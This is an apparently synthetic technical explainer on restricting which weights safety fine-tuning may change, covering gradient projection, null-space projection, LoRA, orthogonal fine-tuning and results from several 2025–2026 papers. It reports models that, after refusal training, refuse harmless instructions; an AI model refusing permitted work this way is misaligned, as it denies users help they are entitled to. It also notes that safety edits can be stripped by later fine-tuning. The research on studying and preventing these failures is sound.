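# Constraining which parameters a safety intervention may touch

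## What it means to confine a safety edit

A safety edit is a change to a language model's weights intended to make the model safer. The most common kind teaches the model to refuse dangerous requests, and another removes dangerous knowledge. Ordinary training can adjust every weight, and some adjustments damage abilities that nobody meant to alter. Confining a safety edit means deciding beforehand which weights, or which combinations of weights, the training may change. Many of the techniques come from continual learning, the study of how a network can learn a new task without losing the old ones.

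### How training changes a weight matrix

A language model reads text as a sequence of tokens (words or pieces of words) and predicts the next one. It turns each token into a vector, a list of thousands of numbers, and passes it through a stack of layers. The main operation in a layer is multiplying a vector x by a weight matrix W to get Wx. A model with eight billion weights has a few hundred such matrices.

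Training needs a loss, a single number that measures how badly the model does on the training examples. The gradient g lists, for every weight, how fast the loss rises as that weight rises. One gradient step moves all the weights a little way in the opposite direction:

θ ← θ − η g

Here θ is the set of all weights, and η, the learning rate, sets the step size. Training repeats the step hundreds or thousands of times. For any one matrix, the steps add up to the update ΔW = W − W₀, where W₀ and W are the matrix before and after training.

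Safety work often uses two kinds of loss. Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) raises the probability of example answers. Direct preference optimization (DPO), which Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023) introduced, takes pairs of answers and raises the probability of the better one relative to the worse.

Refusal training is the running example here. *Decoupling Safety into Orthogonal Subspace* (Mou, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) uses about 4,000 jailbreak prompts, which are harmful requests worded to get past a model's refusals. The prompts cover nine kinds of harm and fifteen styles of attack, and each is paired with a safe answer written by GPT-4. Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) on these pairs makes the safe answers more likely. A second model then checks the trained model's replies to new attacks, and the attack success rate is the share it judges unsafe.

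### The alignment tax

A model's alignment tax, which some papers call the safety tax, is the general ability it loses through safety training. In *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) used the term for the drop in GPT-3's scores on tests of reading comprehension, common sense and French-to-English translation after OpenAI trained it on human preferences. In *Safety Alignment as Continual Learning*, Sun, Zhang and colleagues (2026) define the tax as the score on a set of general tests before safety training minus the score after. *SAVeR²* (2026) calculates it the same way, but only on reasoning tests.

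The loss of capability from safety training can look very large. Mou and colleagues trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, an open model from Meta, to refuse harmful requests, using only safety data and allowing every weight to change. The success rate of one set of jailbreaks fell from 18.30% to 0.05%, but the model's score on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam in 57 subjects, fell from 54.48 to 9.34.

MMLU questions have four options, so random guessing would score about 25. A score of 9.34 means that the model had mostly stopped giving answers the scorer could accept. Mou and colleagues counted a reply as correct only if it began with the right letter, and when they read the replies of models trained this way, they found frequent refusals of harmless instructions. The same Llama model lost only about two points on a programming test (68.63 to 66.28), but thirteen on mathematics (45.8 to 32.6). So at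 least part of the collapse comes from refusals, and part is probably real damage to the model's abilities.

Benchmark scores often mix two different failures, refusing to answer and not knowing the answer. *The Alignment Veto* (2025) measured how much refusals lowered scores on cultural knowledge across 26 models. The average loss was 7.3 points, or 6.2 after correcting for replies that an automatic judge had mislabelled as refusals. For two models, the correction removed more than half of the measured loss.

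The size of the tax also depends on the training data and the test. Sun and colleagues trained the same Llama model on 10,000 examples from a different safety dataset, again with no constraint, and its MMLU score fell from 71.07 to 70.00. (The starting scores differ by more than sixteen points for the same model, which suggests how much the scoring method matters.) But its score on an instruction-following test fell from 67.28 to 57.12. *A Comprehensive Survey on Trustworthiness in Reasoning with Large Language Models* (2025) includes the word "inevitably" in its definition of the tax, which seems too strong. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026), a survey of evaluation failures, treats the evidence as a reason to measure safety and usefulness together, not as proof that improving one must reduce the other.

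### The usual remedies, and the case for confinement

In *Mitigating the Safety Alignment Tax with Null-Space Constrained Policy Optimization*, Niu, Xiao and colleagues (2025) express developers' goal as a constrained problem: minimize the safety loss without letting general performance fall by more than a small tolerance ε. General performance is a set of test scores, which take a lot of compute to calculate at every training step and have no usable gradient. Every remedy therefore controls something else, which developers hope will preserve performance.

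Developers commonly use three remedies. They can mix general data into the safety training, as Ouyang and colleagues did when they alternated their updates with updates on the original pretraining text. They can add a KL penalty, a term in the loss that grows as the model's output probabilities move away from those of a reference model, usually the model before this stage of training. They can also average the weights from before and after training. In *Mitigating the Alignment Tax of RLHF*, Lin, Lin and colleagues (2023) found that averaging gave a better trade-off than nearly all the alternatives they tried on a three-billion-weight model, though it too lost some of the alignment gain.

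Sun and colleagues call data mixing and KL penalties "soft constraints". Both restrain the whole safety update rather than just the part that does the harm. Niu and colleagues object that when the reference model is unsafe, the KL penalty keeps the updated model close to unsafe behaviour.

Confinement rests on the idea that a model's weights can change in billions of independent directions, and learning to refuse presumably requires only a few of them. Unconstrained training moves along whatever directions lower the safety loss, including some that general abilities depend on. If developers could identify those directions and leave them alone, the model might learn to refuse with little loss of general ability. *Preference Data Selection for Mitigating the Alignment Tax in Large Language Models* (2026) describes this loss, the alignment tax, as a form of catastrophic forgetting, in which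 a network loses old skills while learning new ones. On that view, the remedy is to stop new learning from overwriting old. Sun and colleagues more cautiously treat interference between updates as one source of the tax and list others, such as poor data and badly calibrated refusals, that no constraint on the weights addresses directly.

### Rank and singular values

Two of the constraints need one piece of linear algebra. Singular value decomposition (SVD) splits any matrix into a sum of simple pieces, each of which takes one input direction, stretches it by some factor and sends it out in one output direction. Take the matrix W₀ = [2 1; 1 2], with the semicolon separating the rows. It turns the input (1, 1) into (3, 3), three times as long, and leaves (1, −1) as it was. Those two facts describe it completely:

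[2 1; 1 2] = 3 × [½ ½; ½ ½] + 1 × [½ −½; −½ ½]

The stretching factors, 3 and 1, are the singular values. The input directions are the right singular vectors, and the output directions are the left singular vectors. They coincide in this example, but not in general. The rank of a matrix is the number of nonzero singular values, which is two here. Without its second piece, the matrix would have rank one and would send (1, −1) to zero.

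### Four constraints

Projection rules out chosen directions for an edit. All combinations of those directions form a subspace, and projecting a vector means removing the part of it that lies in the subspace (or keeping only that part). Suppose a model has two weights, the gradient of the safety loss is (3, 4), and the gradient of a loss on general text is (1, 0). For small steps, only changes to the first weight affect the general loss, so projection removes that component and turns (3, 4) into (0, 4). The resulting step still lowers the safety loss, but more slowly. In a real model, the forbidden directions are capability directions, which researchers estimate from a small general-purpose dataset called the reference data.

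Freezing keeps chosen weights at their old values while the rest train freely. Projection rules out a direction of change, which can involve many weights at once. For example, it can prevent the first two entries of a row from rising together and still let one rise while the other falls. Freezing can't do this, because it either fixes an entry completely or leaves it free to change.

LoRA (low-rank adaptation) limits the rank of an update. It leaves the original weights W₀ unchanged and trains an added product BA, where B is a tall, thin matrix and A is a short, wide one. For a 4,096 × 4,096 matrix, a rank of 8 reduces the trainable parameters from 16.8 million to 65,536. Developers also choose which matrices receive an adapter, so LoRA can limit where the update applies. *LoRA* (2021) proposed the method to save memory and computation, so it limits how many directions the update can use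 but lets training choose which ones.

Orthogonal fine-tuning (OFT) lets an edit change a layer's weights only by rotating or reflecting them. *Controlling Text-to-Image Diffusion by Orthogonal Finetuning* (Qiu, Liu and colleagues, 2023) introduced it for image generators. OFT multiplies the old weight matrix by a learned one instead of adding an update, so W = RW₀, where RᵀR = I is the algebraic condition for a rotation or reflection. All the neurons in a layer turn together, so the angles between them stay the same. Qiu and colleagues proposed this because they suspected that a network's knowledge lies largely in those angles. The rotation may be large, and the resulting change in the weights can have full rank.

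### Four meanings of "orthogonal"

Papers on all these methods use the word "orthogonal", but they apply it to different vectors. Two vectors are orthogonal when they are at right angles, which means that multiplying them entry by entry and adding the products gives zero.

Gradient projection treats all the model's weights as a single vector and makes one gradient orthogonal to another. *Orthogonal Gradient Descent for Continual Learning* (2019) kept each new step orthogonal to the gradients of the network's predictions on earlier tasks. Sun and colleagues do the same with the gradients of losses on general data. This protects those predictions or losses only to first order, so the protection is accurate for very small steps and weakens as the weights move.

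Niu and colleagues instead record the inputs K that reach a layer while the unedited model reads general text, and confine the edit by requiring ΔW K = 0. Updates that meet this requirement form the null space of the recorded inputs. The layer's output on those inputs stays exactly the same, however large the update is. With the matrix above and the recorded input (1, 1), the update ΔW = [1 −1; 0 0] qualifies because it turns (1, 1) into (0, 0), so the output remains (3, 3).

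Mou and colleagues compare an adapter with the weights it modifies by checking whether the leading right singular vectors of ΔW are orthogonal to those of W₀. The update [1 −1; 0 0] passes this test too, since its one input direction is (1, −1) and the strongest input direction of W₀ is (1, 1). But the test uses no general text. If ordinary text produced the input (1, 0), the same update would change the output from (2, 1) to (3, 1). The comparison also has to be limited to the strongest few singular vectors (eight, in most of Mou and colleagues' measurements), because the singular vectors of a full-rank square matrix span the whole space and only a zero update can be orthogonal to all of them. *OrthoGeoLoRA* (2026) distinguishes this relation to the old weights from another use of orthogonality in the LoRA literature, in which adapters for different tasks are orthogonal to one another.

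In OFT, "orthogonal" describes the matrix R, and the change in the weights need not be at right angles to anything. If R is a quarter turn, [0 −1; 1 0], then RW₀ = [−1 −2; 2 1], whose columns have the same lengths as before and the same angle between them. But Qiu and colleagues store each neuron as a column and compute the output as Wᵀx, so the output for the input (1, 1) changes from (3, 3) to (1, −1). A finding about updates that are "orthogonal" in one of these senses is therefore not evidence about the others.

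### Confining the edit and confining what comes after

The same mathematics has a second use, which is to protect an earlier safety edit when someone later fine-tunes the model for another job, since that fine-tuning can damage safety. Kim, Won and colleagues (2026) work on this problem in *Rethinking LLM Fine-Tuning via Weight Space Reparameterization*. When they fine-tuned a safety-trained Llama-2-7B on another task, its average score under four kinds of attack, where lower is safer, was 53.84 with no protection and 18.43 with half the weights frozen. Such results help show where safety sits in the weights. They do not show whether a confined safety edit spares general ability, because the constraint in these experiments protects safety from training on a new task.

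### Three questions to put to a constraint

The obvious test is whether a confined edit reduces general ability less than an unconfined edit that makes the model equally safe. Safety has to be equal because an edit that changes nothing would preserve all of the model's ability without making it safer.

Training can also produce a shortcut solution, a change that satisfies the training objective without producing the intended behaviour. When refusal training uses only harmful prompts, a model can satisfy the objective by refusing everything, because nothing in the loss penalises it. The models that refused harmless instructions in Mou and colleagues' experiment had moved partly towards this shortcut. A constraint might rule out such solutions, but it might also leave the shortcut as the easiest change still available.

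It is unclear whether confining a safety edit makes it easier to reverse, and whether that would be desirable. A developer who finds that an edit has made a model useless to nurses or chemists will want to remove it cleanly, which is easy if the edit is a separate LoRA adapter. But other reversals are unwelcome. *Beyond Token-Level Guidance* (2026) recounts earlier findings that fine-tuning on ordinary instruction data, with no harmful intent, can weaken a model's refusals. *The Geometry of Alignment Collapse* (2026) argues that this can happen even when the first steps of the new training point away from the directions that safety depends on, because the curvature of the loss can steer training back towards them. An edit confined to a few known directions may be easy to remove, both for the developer and for anyone else who has the weights.

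## Removing capability directions from the safety gradient

Projection leaves every weight trainable and changes only the direction of each step. Sun and colleagues apply it to safety training in a method called orthogonal gradient projection for safety alignment (OGPSA). They published the method in February 2026 and ran most of their detailed tests on Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, an open model from Alibaba with about seven billion weights.

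### The algorithm

OGPSA adds a few operations to an ordinary training loop.

1. Choose M small reference datasets, each standing for one general ability. Sun and colleagues use two, with 200 examples each. One comes from UltraFeedback, a collection of rated chatbot answers, and stands for helpfulness. The other comes from HaluEval, which pairs correct answers with made-up ones, and stands for truthfulness.
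2. Compute the gradient of the loss on each dataset, which gives vectors r₁ to r_M.
3. Turn these gradients into perpendicular vectors of length one by the Gram–Schmidt procedure. The first is u₁ = r₁/‖r₁‖. For each later gradient, subtract the parts that lie along the vectors already found, v_k = r_k − Σⱼ⟨r_k, uⱼ⟩uⱼ, and divide what remains by its length. (The brackets stand for the product that is zero when two vectors are orthogonal.) If the remainder is shorter than a threshold δ, drop it, because that gradient nearly duplicates the earlier ones.
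4. Make the resulting vectors the columns of a matrix U. Compute the safety gradient g on the next batch and remove its capability part: g̃ = g − U(Uᵀg).
5. Take the step θ ← θ − η g̃.
6. Repeat steps 4 and 5, and rebuild U every K steps, because the reference gradients change as the weights move.

Step 3 is needed because reference gradients are usually not orthogonal to each other. Suppose g = (3, 4, 0) and the reference gradients are (1, 0, 0) and (1, 0, 1). The projections of g onto these two vectors are (3, 0, 0) and (1.5, 0, 1.5). Subtracting both from g leaves (−1.5, 4, −1.5), which is not orthogonal to either reference gradient. Gram–Schmidt replaces the second gradient with (0, 0, 1). Subtracting the projections of g onto (1, 0, 0) and (0, 0, 1) then leaves (0, 4, 0), which is orthogonal to both reference gradients.

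With 10,000 safety examples in batches of 128, DPO takes about 78 steps for its single pass and SFT about 234 for its three. Sun and colleagues estimate the capability directions and rebuild U every 5 steps in DPO (16 times in total) and every 30 steps in SFT (8 times).

### The first-order guarantee

For a small change Δθ in the weights, a first-order Taylor expansion approximates the loss on reference dataset i:

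Lᵢ(θ + Δθ) ≈ Lᵢ(θ) + ⟨rᵢ, Δθ⟩

OGPSA updates the parameters by Δθ = −η g̃. Since g̃ is orthogonal to every rᵢ, the last term is zero, so to first order the update does not change any reference loss.

Sun and colleagues also prove that, among the directions this rule permits, the negative projected gradient reduces the safety loss fastest. Let v be any unit vector orthogonal to all the reference gradients, and split the safety gradient into g = g∥ + g̃, where g∥ lies in the protected subspace and g̃ is the projected gradient. A small step along v changes the safety loss at the rate ⟨g, v⟩, which equals ⟨g̃, v⟩ because v is orthogonal to g∥. If g̃ is nonzero, the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality implies that this rate is at least −‖g̃‖, and that it reaches this minimum only when v = −g̃/‖g̃‖.

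Projection reduces the safety progress made in each step. With (1, 0, 0) as the only protected direction, g = (3, 4, 0) again becomes g̃ = (0, 4, 0). An ordinary step lowers the safety loss by about η‖g‖² = 25η and the projected step by about η‖g̃‖² = 16η, so projection keeps 16/25 of the first-order gain. Part of the shortfall arises because the projected step is shorter; if it were scaled to the length of the ordinary step, it would keep 4/5 of the gain.

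Adding protected directions can only reduce the gain further. If (1, 1, 0) were also a reference gradient, the protected plane would contain all of g and training would stop. Protecting two directions out of seven billion would not cause this. A random vector with seven billion dimensions would have almost no component along those two, so projection makes a difference only if the safety gradient has a noticeable component along the reference gradients.

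### Where the guarantee ends

The first-order Taylor expansion leaves out curvature. Suppose the reference loss in the example also has a second derivative of 1 along the second weight. The projected step (0, −4η, 0) then raises this loss by 8η², which is 0.0008 for η = 0.01 but 2 for η = 0.5. Whether these errors add up over many training steps depends on the shape of the loss.

The protected directions are also only estimates. OGPSA computes them from small batches and reuses them for several steps while the true gradients drift. Reference losses are also imperfect measures of ability, since a model can keep the same loss on 200 chatbot answers while getting worse at following instructions. Sun and colleagues warn that their result applies only locally and to the chosen losses, and doesn't guarantee that all capability measures are preserved.

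Abilities outside the reference data have no formal protection, but some survived anyway. When projection used the usual two reference sets, neither of which is a mathematics set, the Qwen model scored 90.83 on grade-school maths problems after SFT, compared with 89.61 without projection. Factual recall also survived when Sun and colleagues replaced both sets with 200 maths problems. Accuracy on SimpleQA, a test of short factual questions, was 3.44%, compared with 0.79% after plain SFT and 3.33% before safety training. With UltraFeedback as the only reference set, accuracy was only 1.16%.

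This helps coverage, but it weakens the idea that each reference direction protects the ability it is named after. The gradients may share something more general, such as a tendency to give a direct answer. A model that learns to decline questions would also score worse on SimpleQA. A developer therefore can't easily tell from the reference data what the projection will protect.

A more ambitious approach is to protect the original pre-training loss. Developers who adapt someone else's model rarely have its pre-training data, so *Estimating and Orthogonalizing Unknown Pre-training Gradients for Continual Fine-tuning* (2026) proposes estimating the pre-training gradient and keeping new updates from conflicting with it. The method is meant for fine-tuning on new tasks in general and is untested as a way of confining a safety edit.

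### What the ablations show

Sun and colleagues varied the number of reference directions, the amount of reference data and the refresh interval. The table gives their DPO results for the Qwen model. StrongReject measures resistance to two kinds of jailbreak, and IFEval measures instruction following. Higher scores are better throughout.

| DPO run | StrongReject | SimpleQA | MMLU | IFEval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
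| Before safety training | 44.83 | 3.33 | 73.50 | 64.33 |
| No projection | 63.60 | 1.57 | 73.43 | 63.22 |
| Helpfulness direction only | 72.75 | 1.94 | 73.21 | 62.48 |
| Truthfulness direction only | 70.74 | 3.17 | 74.36 | 61.74 |
| One direction from mixed data | 72.87 | 3.28 | 73.07 | 61.00 |
| Two directions, refresh every 2 steps | 80.59 | 3.49 | 72.36 | 59.89 |
| Two directions, refresh every 5 steps | 72.64 | 3.35 | 72.79 | 63.40 |
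| Two directions, refresh every 10 steps | 65.04 | 2.91 | 72.93 | 61.92 |
| Two directions, never refreshed | 65.07 | 1.50 | 74.93 | 60.81 |

Projection had its clearest effect on SimpleQA. Plain DPO halved the score, and projection restored it when the reference data included truthful answers and the directions were refreshed during training. Without a refresh, the benefit disappeared in both DPO and SFT (SFT scored 1.02 with fixed directions and 3.61 with a refresh every 30 steps). MMLU barely fell under plain DPO, so projection had little to recover, and the run with no refresh had the highest MMLU score.

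Sun and colleagues conclude that two separate directions work better than one averaged from the same data, but the evidence for this looks weak. In DPO, it comes mainly from IFEval, where two directions scored 63.40 and the average scored 61.00. In SFT, the averaged direction did slightly better on IFEval (63.40 against 63.03) and StrongReject (88.60 against 87.43), and slightly worse on SimpleQA and MMLU.

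The amount of reference data mattered little between 50 and 200 examples per direction. SimpleQA stayed between 3.24 and 3.37 in the DPO runs. IFEval was 61.18 with 50 examples, 64.33 with 100, 61.92 with 150 and 63.40 with 200. This looks like noise of two or three points, which is as large as many of the differences between methods. The paper has no error bars. It also reports scores of 89.97 in the main comparison and 87.07 in the ablations for what seems to be the same SFT configuration on a test of helpfulness, honesty and harmlessness.

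In theory, projection slows safety learning to first order, but with DPO it made the model safer, and refreshing more often made it safer still. Projection also reduced the success rate of I-GCG, an attack that searches automatically for text that breaks a model's refusals, from 54% after plain DPO to 24%. SFT fit the theory better on StrongReject, where projection lowered the safety score from 90.48 to 87.43. A possible explanation for the DPO results, which none of the ablations tests, is that the safety pairs and the general pairs both reward something superficial, such as polished prose. Once projection removed that shared component, DPO would have to learn the difference between safe and unsafe answers.

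OGPSA's projection added 61% to the training time of plain SFT but only 11% to the number of tokens processed. Plain SFT took 1 hour 49 minutes, and SFT with projection took 2 hours 56 minutes. SFT with 10,000 general examples added to the data took 4 hours 5 minutes. Most of the extra time with OGPSA probably comes from the projection itself, which multiplies vectors with billions of entries at every step, across several processors.

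### Origins in continual learning

The idea goes back to work on small image classifiers. Lopez-Paz and Ranzato (2017), in *Gradient Episodic Memory for Continual Learning*, stored a few examples from each old task k and computed the gradient rₖ of the loss on them at every step. Their method, GEM, requires only that the old losses do not rise. If the new gradient g satisfies ⟨g, rₖ⟩ ≥ 0 for every old task, GEM uses it unchanged. Otherwise it replaces g with the closest vector that does. Finding that vector is an optimization problem with one variable per old task, however many weights the network has.

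The worked example shows how GEM differs from OGPSA. If the reference gradient is (1, 0, 0), an ordinary safety step along −(3, 4, 0) lowers both the safety loss and the reference loss. GEM allows the full step. OGPSA removes the first component, which loses 9/25 of the safety gain and all of the benefit to general ability. If the reference gradient is (−1, 0, 0), the two objectives conflict, and both methods reduce the safety gradient to (0, 4, 0). OGPSA therefore takes the steepest step that leaves the reference losses unchanged, though there may be a steeper step that doesn't increase them.

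On a sequence of 20 rotated-digit tasks, Lopez-Paz and Ranzato's network reached 86% average accuracy with GEM and 53% with ordinary training. With GEM, learning later tasks raised accuracy on earlier ones by 5 points. When the network made five passes over the data instead of one, learning later tasks lowered accuracy on earlier ones by 2 points, which is consistent with a guarantee that weakens as steps accumulate.

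*SAVeR²* applies the one-sided rule to the safety training of reasoning models. It compares the safety gradient g with a gradient r from reasoning problems, and subtracts (⟨g, r⟩/‖r‖²)r from g only when ⟨g, r⟩ is negative. It then adds a multiple of r, so the model also trains on the reasoning problems. *Two Complementary Perspectives to Continual Learning* (2023) criticizes GEM for using its stored examples of old tasks only to limit updates, when it could also learn from them. Adding r answers this criticism, which applies equally to OGPSA.

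The theorem in *SAVeR²* is more modest than the paper's description of the projection as "effectively eliminating the safety tax". After T steps, the loss of reasoning performance is at most (L/2) Σ ηₜ²‖dₜ‖², where ηₜ is the step size, dₜ is the combined update and L limits how quickly the gradient can change. This bounds the second-order error, but L is unknown for large models. On a seven-billion-weight model, removing the reasoning-preserving mechanism lowered a mathematics score from 93.06 to 90.60 and a programming score from 33.73 to 32.53. The programming score was 39.76 before safety training, so most of the drop in programming from safety training remained with the projection in place.

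*SAVeR²* also chooses which reasoning problems to use, keeping those whose gradients conflict least with the safety gradient. This preserves more of the safety signal, but it seems to leave out the problems that safety training would harm most, which are the ones that most need protection.

Gradient projection memory (GPM), which Saha, Garg and Roy introduced in 2021, uses inputs instead of losses. It records the inputs to each layer on old tasks, finds the few directions that account for most of them, and removes the part of every new gradient that would act on those directions. Sun and colleagues compared GPM with OGPSA on the Qwen model with SFT. OGPSA did better on all six general tests, but by only 0.2 to 1.5 points on every test except SimpleQA (3.61 against 1.06). On safety, OGPSA scored slightly higher on StrongReject (87.37 against 86.66), but GPM refused more of the toxic requests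 taken from real conversations (61.60% against 57.60%).

Sun and colleagues compare the methods by averaging each one's percentage change over ten benchmarks, which gives 39.06 for OGPSA and 32.64 for GPM. OGPSA's lead comes entirely from SimpleQA, where GPM's drop from 3.33 to 1.06 counts as a 68% loss. On the other nine benchmarks, GPM has the higher average, 43.8 to 42.5. The test supports OGPSA as a way to preserve factual recall, but doesn't establish a general advantage over the older GPM.

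### Why the optimizer matters

Lopez-Paz and Ranzato trained with plain gradient descent, so each update followed the projected gradient directly. Developers normally train language models with Adam or its variant AdamW. Adam keeps two running averages for every weight, one of the gradient and one of its square, and divides the first by the square root of the second. Each weight therefore has its own step size.

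That rescaling can undo a projection. Suppose the protected direction is (1, 1) and projection has left the gradient (−1, 1), which is orthogonal to it. If recent gradients for the second weight have been four times as large as for the first, Adam might divide the entries by 1 and 4, giving (−1, 0.25). The step is then (η, −0.25η), and a reference loss with gradient (1, 1) rises by 0.75η. This is a first-order increase, exactly the kind that projection should prevent. (A protected direction such as (1, 0, 0) hides the problem, because rescaling a zero leaves it at zero. Real capability directions involve nearly all the weights.)

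*Model Compression with Exact Budget Constraints via Riemannian Manifolds* (2026) analyses the same effect in another setting. It splits Adam's rescaling into a uniform part, which preserves orthogonality, and an uneven part, which causes all the leakage. Gradient clipping also preserves orthogonality, because it shortens the whole gradient by one factor.

After OGPSA rebuilds U, Adam's running average of the gradient still contains earlier gradients from which OGPSA removed only the old directions, so these may have components along the new ones.

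OGPSA's proof and pseudocode assume the plain step θ − η g̃, and the training details in the paper don't name an optimizer. In the code that Sun, Zhang and colleagues released as *OGPSA*, both example commands select AdamW and the instructions mention no correction for it, so the guarantee doesn't strictly cover the training those commands run. Weight decay, which would also push the weights in unprojected directions, is zero in the paper's experiments. The example DPO command lists only UltraFeedback as reference data, although the paper's main DPO results use two reference sets. In the ablations, the UltraFeedback direction alone recovered little of the SimpleQA score.

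The leakage may be small in practice. Chen, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting Over-refusal in Safety-aligned Large Language Models*, measured it for a different projection, meant to stop models from refusing harmless requests that sound dangerous. They take the gradients from such requests and remove the ten main directions of the gradients from harmful ones. After AdamW's rescaling, the removed directions made up 3.6% to 4.7% of the step's length on three models, compared with about 30% without projection. The rescaling therefore undid only a small part of the projection, but the measurement covers only the rescaling, not the running average of past gradients.

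That average may matter too. In *Hidden Failure Modes of Gradient Modification under Adam in Continual Learning* (2026), extending the protection to the optimizer's stored averages reduced forgetting by 1.5 to 1.9 points under Adam and by 0.9 to 1.1 points under gradient descent with momentum, which stores only the first average. The paper calls this comparison "suggestive rather than conclusive" because the two optimizers also differ in other ways.

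One possible fix is to change the optimizer. *Subspace Networks* (2025) keeps weight matrices inside a chosen subspace by giving all the weights in a row the same scaling factor. This works when the constraint applies to each row separately. OGPSA's directions span the whole model, so the same approach would need a single factor for all the weights, which would sacrifice Adam's main advantage.

A simpler repair is to project twice, once before Adam and once after. If P = I − UUᵀ is the projection and D is Adam's rescaling, then the step, ignoring the running average of the gradient, is −ηPDPg, which is orthogonal to every protected direction. It still lowers the safety loss, by about η(Pg)ᵀD(Pg), which is positive because Adam's scaling factors are all positive. Projecting only after Adam could raise the loss, since PDg can point against g. The second projection would add one more pass through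 U at every step.

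## Choosing updates that leave ordinary inputs unaffected

Null-space projection preserves each layer's outputs on ordinary text by allowing only weight updates ΔW that satisfy ΔW K = 0, where K holds the layer's recorded inputs. Gradient projection preserves only the value of a loss, and only for small steps. In December 2025, Niu and colleagues applied null-space projection to safety training in a method called null-space constrained policy optimization (NSPO).

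NSPO is based on group relative policy optimization (GRPO), an existing reinforcement learning algorithm. The model writes several answers to each prompt, and a second model scores them for safety. Training raises the probability of answers that score above the group's average and lowers that of the rest. Unlike GRPO, NSPO projects the gradient and has no KL penalty.

### Building the projector

1. Run the unedited model on general text and record the vector that enters each weight matrix at every token. These vectors are the columns of K, which has d rows (the length of one input) and N columns (the number of tokens). NSPO uses 1,000 examples of general instructions, mathematics and code.
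2. Compute KKᵀ. This matrix is only d × d, however much text goes into it.
3. Decompose KKᵀ into its eigenvectors, which are d perpendicular directions of length one. The eigenvalue of a direction u is λ = Σₜ(u·kₜ)², where kₜ is the input at token t, so it measures how much the recorded inputs use that direction.
4. Keep the eigenvectors with eigenvalues of zero (in practice, near zero), make them the columns of Û, and form the projector P = ÛÛᵀ.
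5. At each training step, replace the safety gradient G of that matrix with GP.

If λ is zero for every direction in Û, no recorded input has a component along any of them, so ÛᵀK = 0. Then GPK = GÛ(ÛᵀK) = 0 at every step. With plain gradient steps, the total update satisfies ΔW K = 0, so (W₀ + ΔW)K = W₀K.

Suppose the only recorded input is (1, 0), so that K = (1, 0)ᵀ and KKᵀ = [1 0; 0 0]. The eigenvectors are (1, 0), with eigenvalue 1, and (0, 1), with eigenvalue 0. Keeping only the second eigenvector gives P = [0 0; 0 1], which turns the update [2 3; 1 4] into [0 3; 0 4]. The original update would have changed the output for (1, 0) by (2, 1), but the new one leaves it unchanged. The output for (0, 1), an input that ordinary text never produces in this example, still changes by (3, 4), and safety training can use that change.

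The protection extends from one matrix to the whole network. On a recorded text, the first altered matrix gives its old outputs. The next altered matrix therefore receives its old inputs, which are recorded in its own K, and gives its old outputs too. This repeats up to the last layer, so the model's predictions stay the same. The same holds for new text if its inputs at every layer are combinations of recorded ones, which is why a thousand examples might protect a broad range of abilities. But every altered part of the network has to meet the condition exactly, because even a small error in one layer gives later layers inputs that differ from the recorded ones.

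Niu and colleagues also prove that a small enough step using the projected gradient doesn't raise the safety loss. To first order, the loss falls at the rate ‖GÛ‖², the part of the squared gradient norm that remains after projection. That part could be small, because this constraint is much tighter than OGPSA's. OGPSA rules out two directions out of seven billion, while here each protected input direction removes one degree of freedom from every row of the matrix. Protecting 3,000 of 4,096 input directions would leave the update about a quarter of its degrees of freedom.

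### The cut-off

An exact null space rarely exists. If a layer's inputs are 4,096 numbers long, 4,096 linearly independent tokens span the whole space, and a thousand examples contain many more tokens than that. The smallest eigenvalues are then tiny but not zero, so projecting onto the exact null space would block all training. NSPO therefore treats every eigenvalue up to 0.0005 as zero. *Gradient Immunity* (2026), which uses null spaces to resist harmful fine-tuning, gives a second reason for a cut-off: finite-precision arithmetic leaves small residual gradients that backpropagation can amplify.

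With a cut-off c, the guarantee becomes a bound on how much a layer's outputs can change. Each direction the projector leaves free has an eigenvalue of at most c, so the squared output changes, summed over all the recorded inputs, are at most c times the sum of the squared entries of ΔW. The protection therefore weakens as the update grows, as with gradient projection.

If the example had a second recorded input, (0, 0.02), KKᵀ would be [1 0; 0 0.0004] and would have no exact null space. Under NSPO's cut-off, (0, 1) would still count as free, and the update [0 3; 0 4] would change the output for the new input by (0.06, 0.08), a small error. With a hundred such tokens, the eigenvalue for (0, 1) would be 0.04, so the projector would protect both directions and safety training couldn't change the matrix at all. Raising the cut-off to 0.05 would free (0, 1) again.

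A higher cut-off thus gives safety training more freedom but protects ordinary inputs less. The example also shows that the effect of a fixed cut-off depends on how much text developers record and how large a layer's inputs are. *Learning in the Null Space* (2026), a continual-learning paper, avoids this problem by setting the cut-off in proportion to the overall size of the inputs.

Niu and colleagues don't report how many directions their cut-off leaves free, but Fang, Tzou and colleagues (2026) report this for a looser rule in *Reasoning-Preserving Fine-Tuning of Post-RL LLMs with Null-Basis LoRA*. Their rule protects the directions that account for 99% of the sum of the eigenvalues and leaves the rest free. In six layers of a three-billion-parameter Qwen model, it left 29% to 45% of the directions free on average, depending on the kind of matrix. For the attention matrices, the free share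 fell from 67% in the first layer to 19% in the deepest of the six.

NB-LoRA protects a model's mathematical reasoning while later fine-tuning teaches it other tasks. It isn't a safety edit, but it shows that an approximate null space can work. Ordinary LoRA training on nine new tasks reduced accuracy on competition mathematics from 63.8% to an average of 13.9%. With NB-LoRA the average was 63.2%, and scores on the new tasks were almost the same as with ordinary LoRA. The constraint came from competition problems alone, yet in a test on five benchmarks it also preserved grade-school maths (84.2% before and 84.3% after). Performance was stable when the protected share was between 80% and 99% but dropped sharply at 75%.

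NB-LoRA also avoids the optimizer problem from the previous section. In NSPO, Adam's uneven rescaling can break the condition ΔW K = 0. NB-LoRA writes the update as ΔW = BCÛᵀ and trains only B and C, so the update stays in the approximate null space however the optimizer changes them.

### NSPO's results

Niu and colleagues trained Llama3-8B-Instruct and Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on about 11,000 prompts, 40% of the public safety dataset PKU-SafeRLHF. The training data included no general tasks. The first seven rows of the table give attack success rates (lower is better), and the last seven give scores on general tests (higher is better).

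| Test | Llama before | Llama with NSPO | Qwen before | Qwen with NSPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AdvBench | 1.36 | 0.06 | 1.28 | 0.29 |
| PKU-SafeRLHF | 3.29 | 2.23 | 2.95 | 0.52 |
| HarmBench | 7.50 | 0.18 | 13.83 | 0.50 |
| JailbreakBench | 2.00 | 1.33 | 3.00 | 0.67 |
| SORRY-Bench | 34.15 | 16.81 | 41.88 | 19.54 |
| HarmfulQA | 1.89 | 0.12 | 3.26 | 0.11 |
| ALERT | 3.81 | 1.00 | 8.62 | 0.81 |
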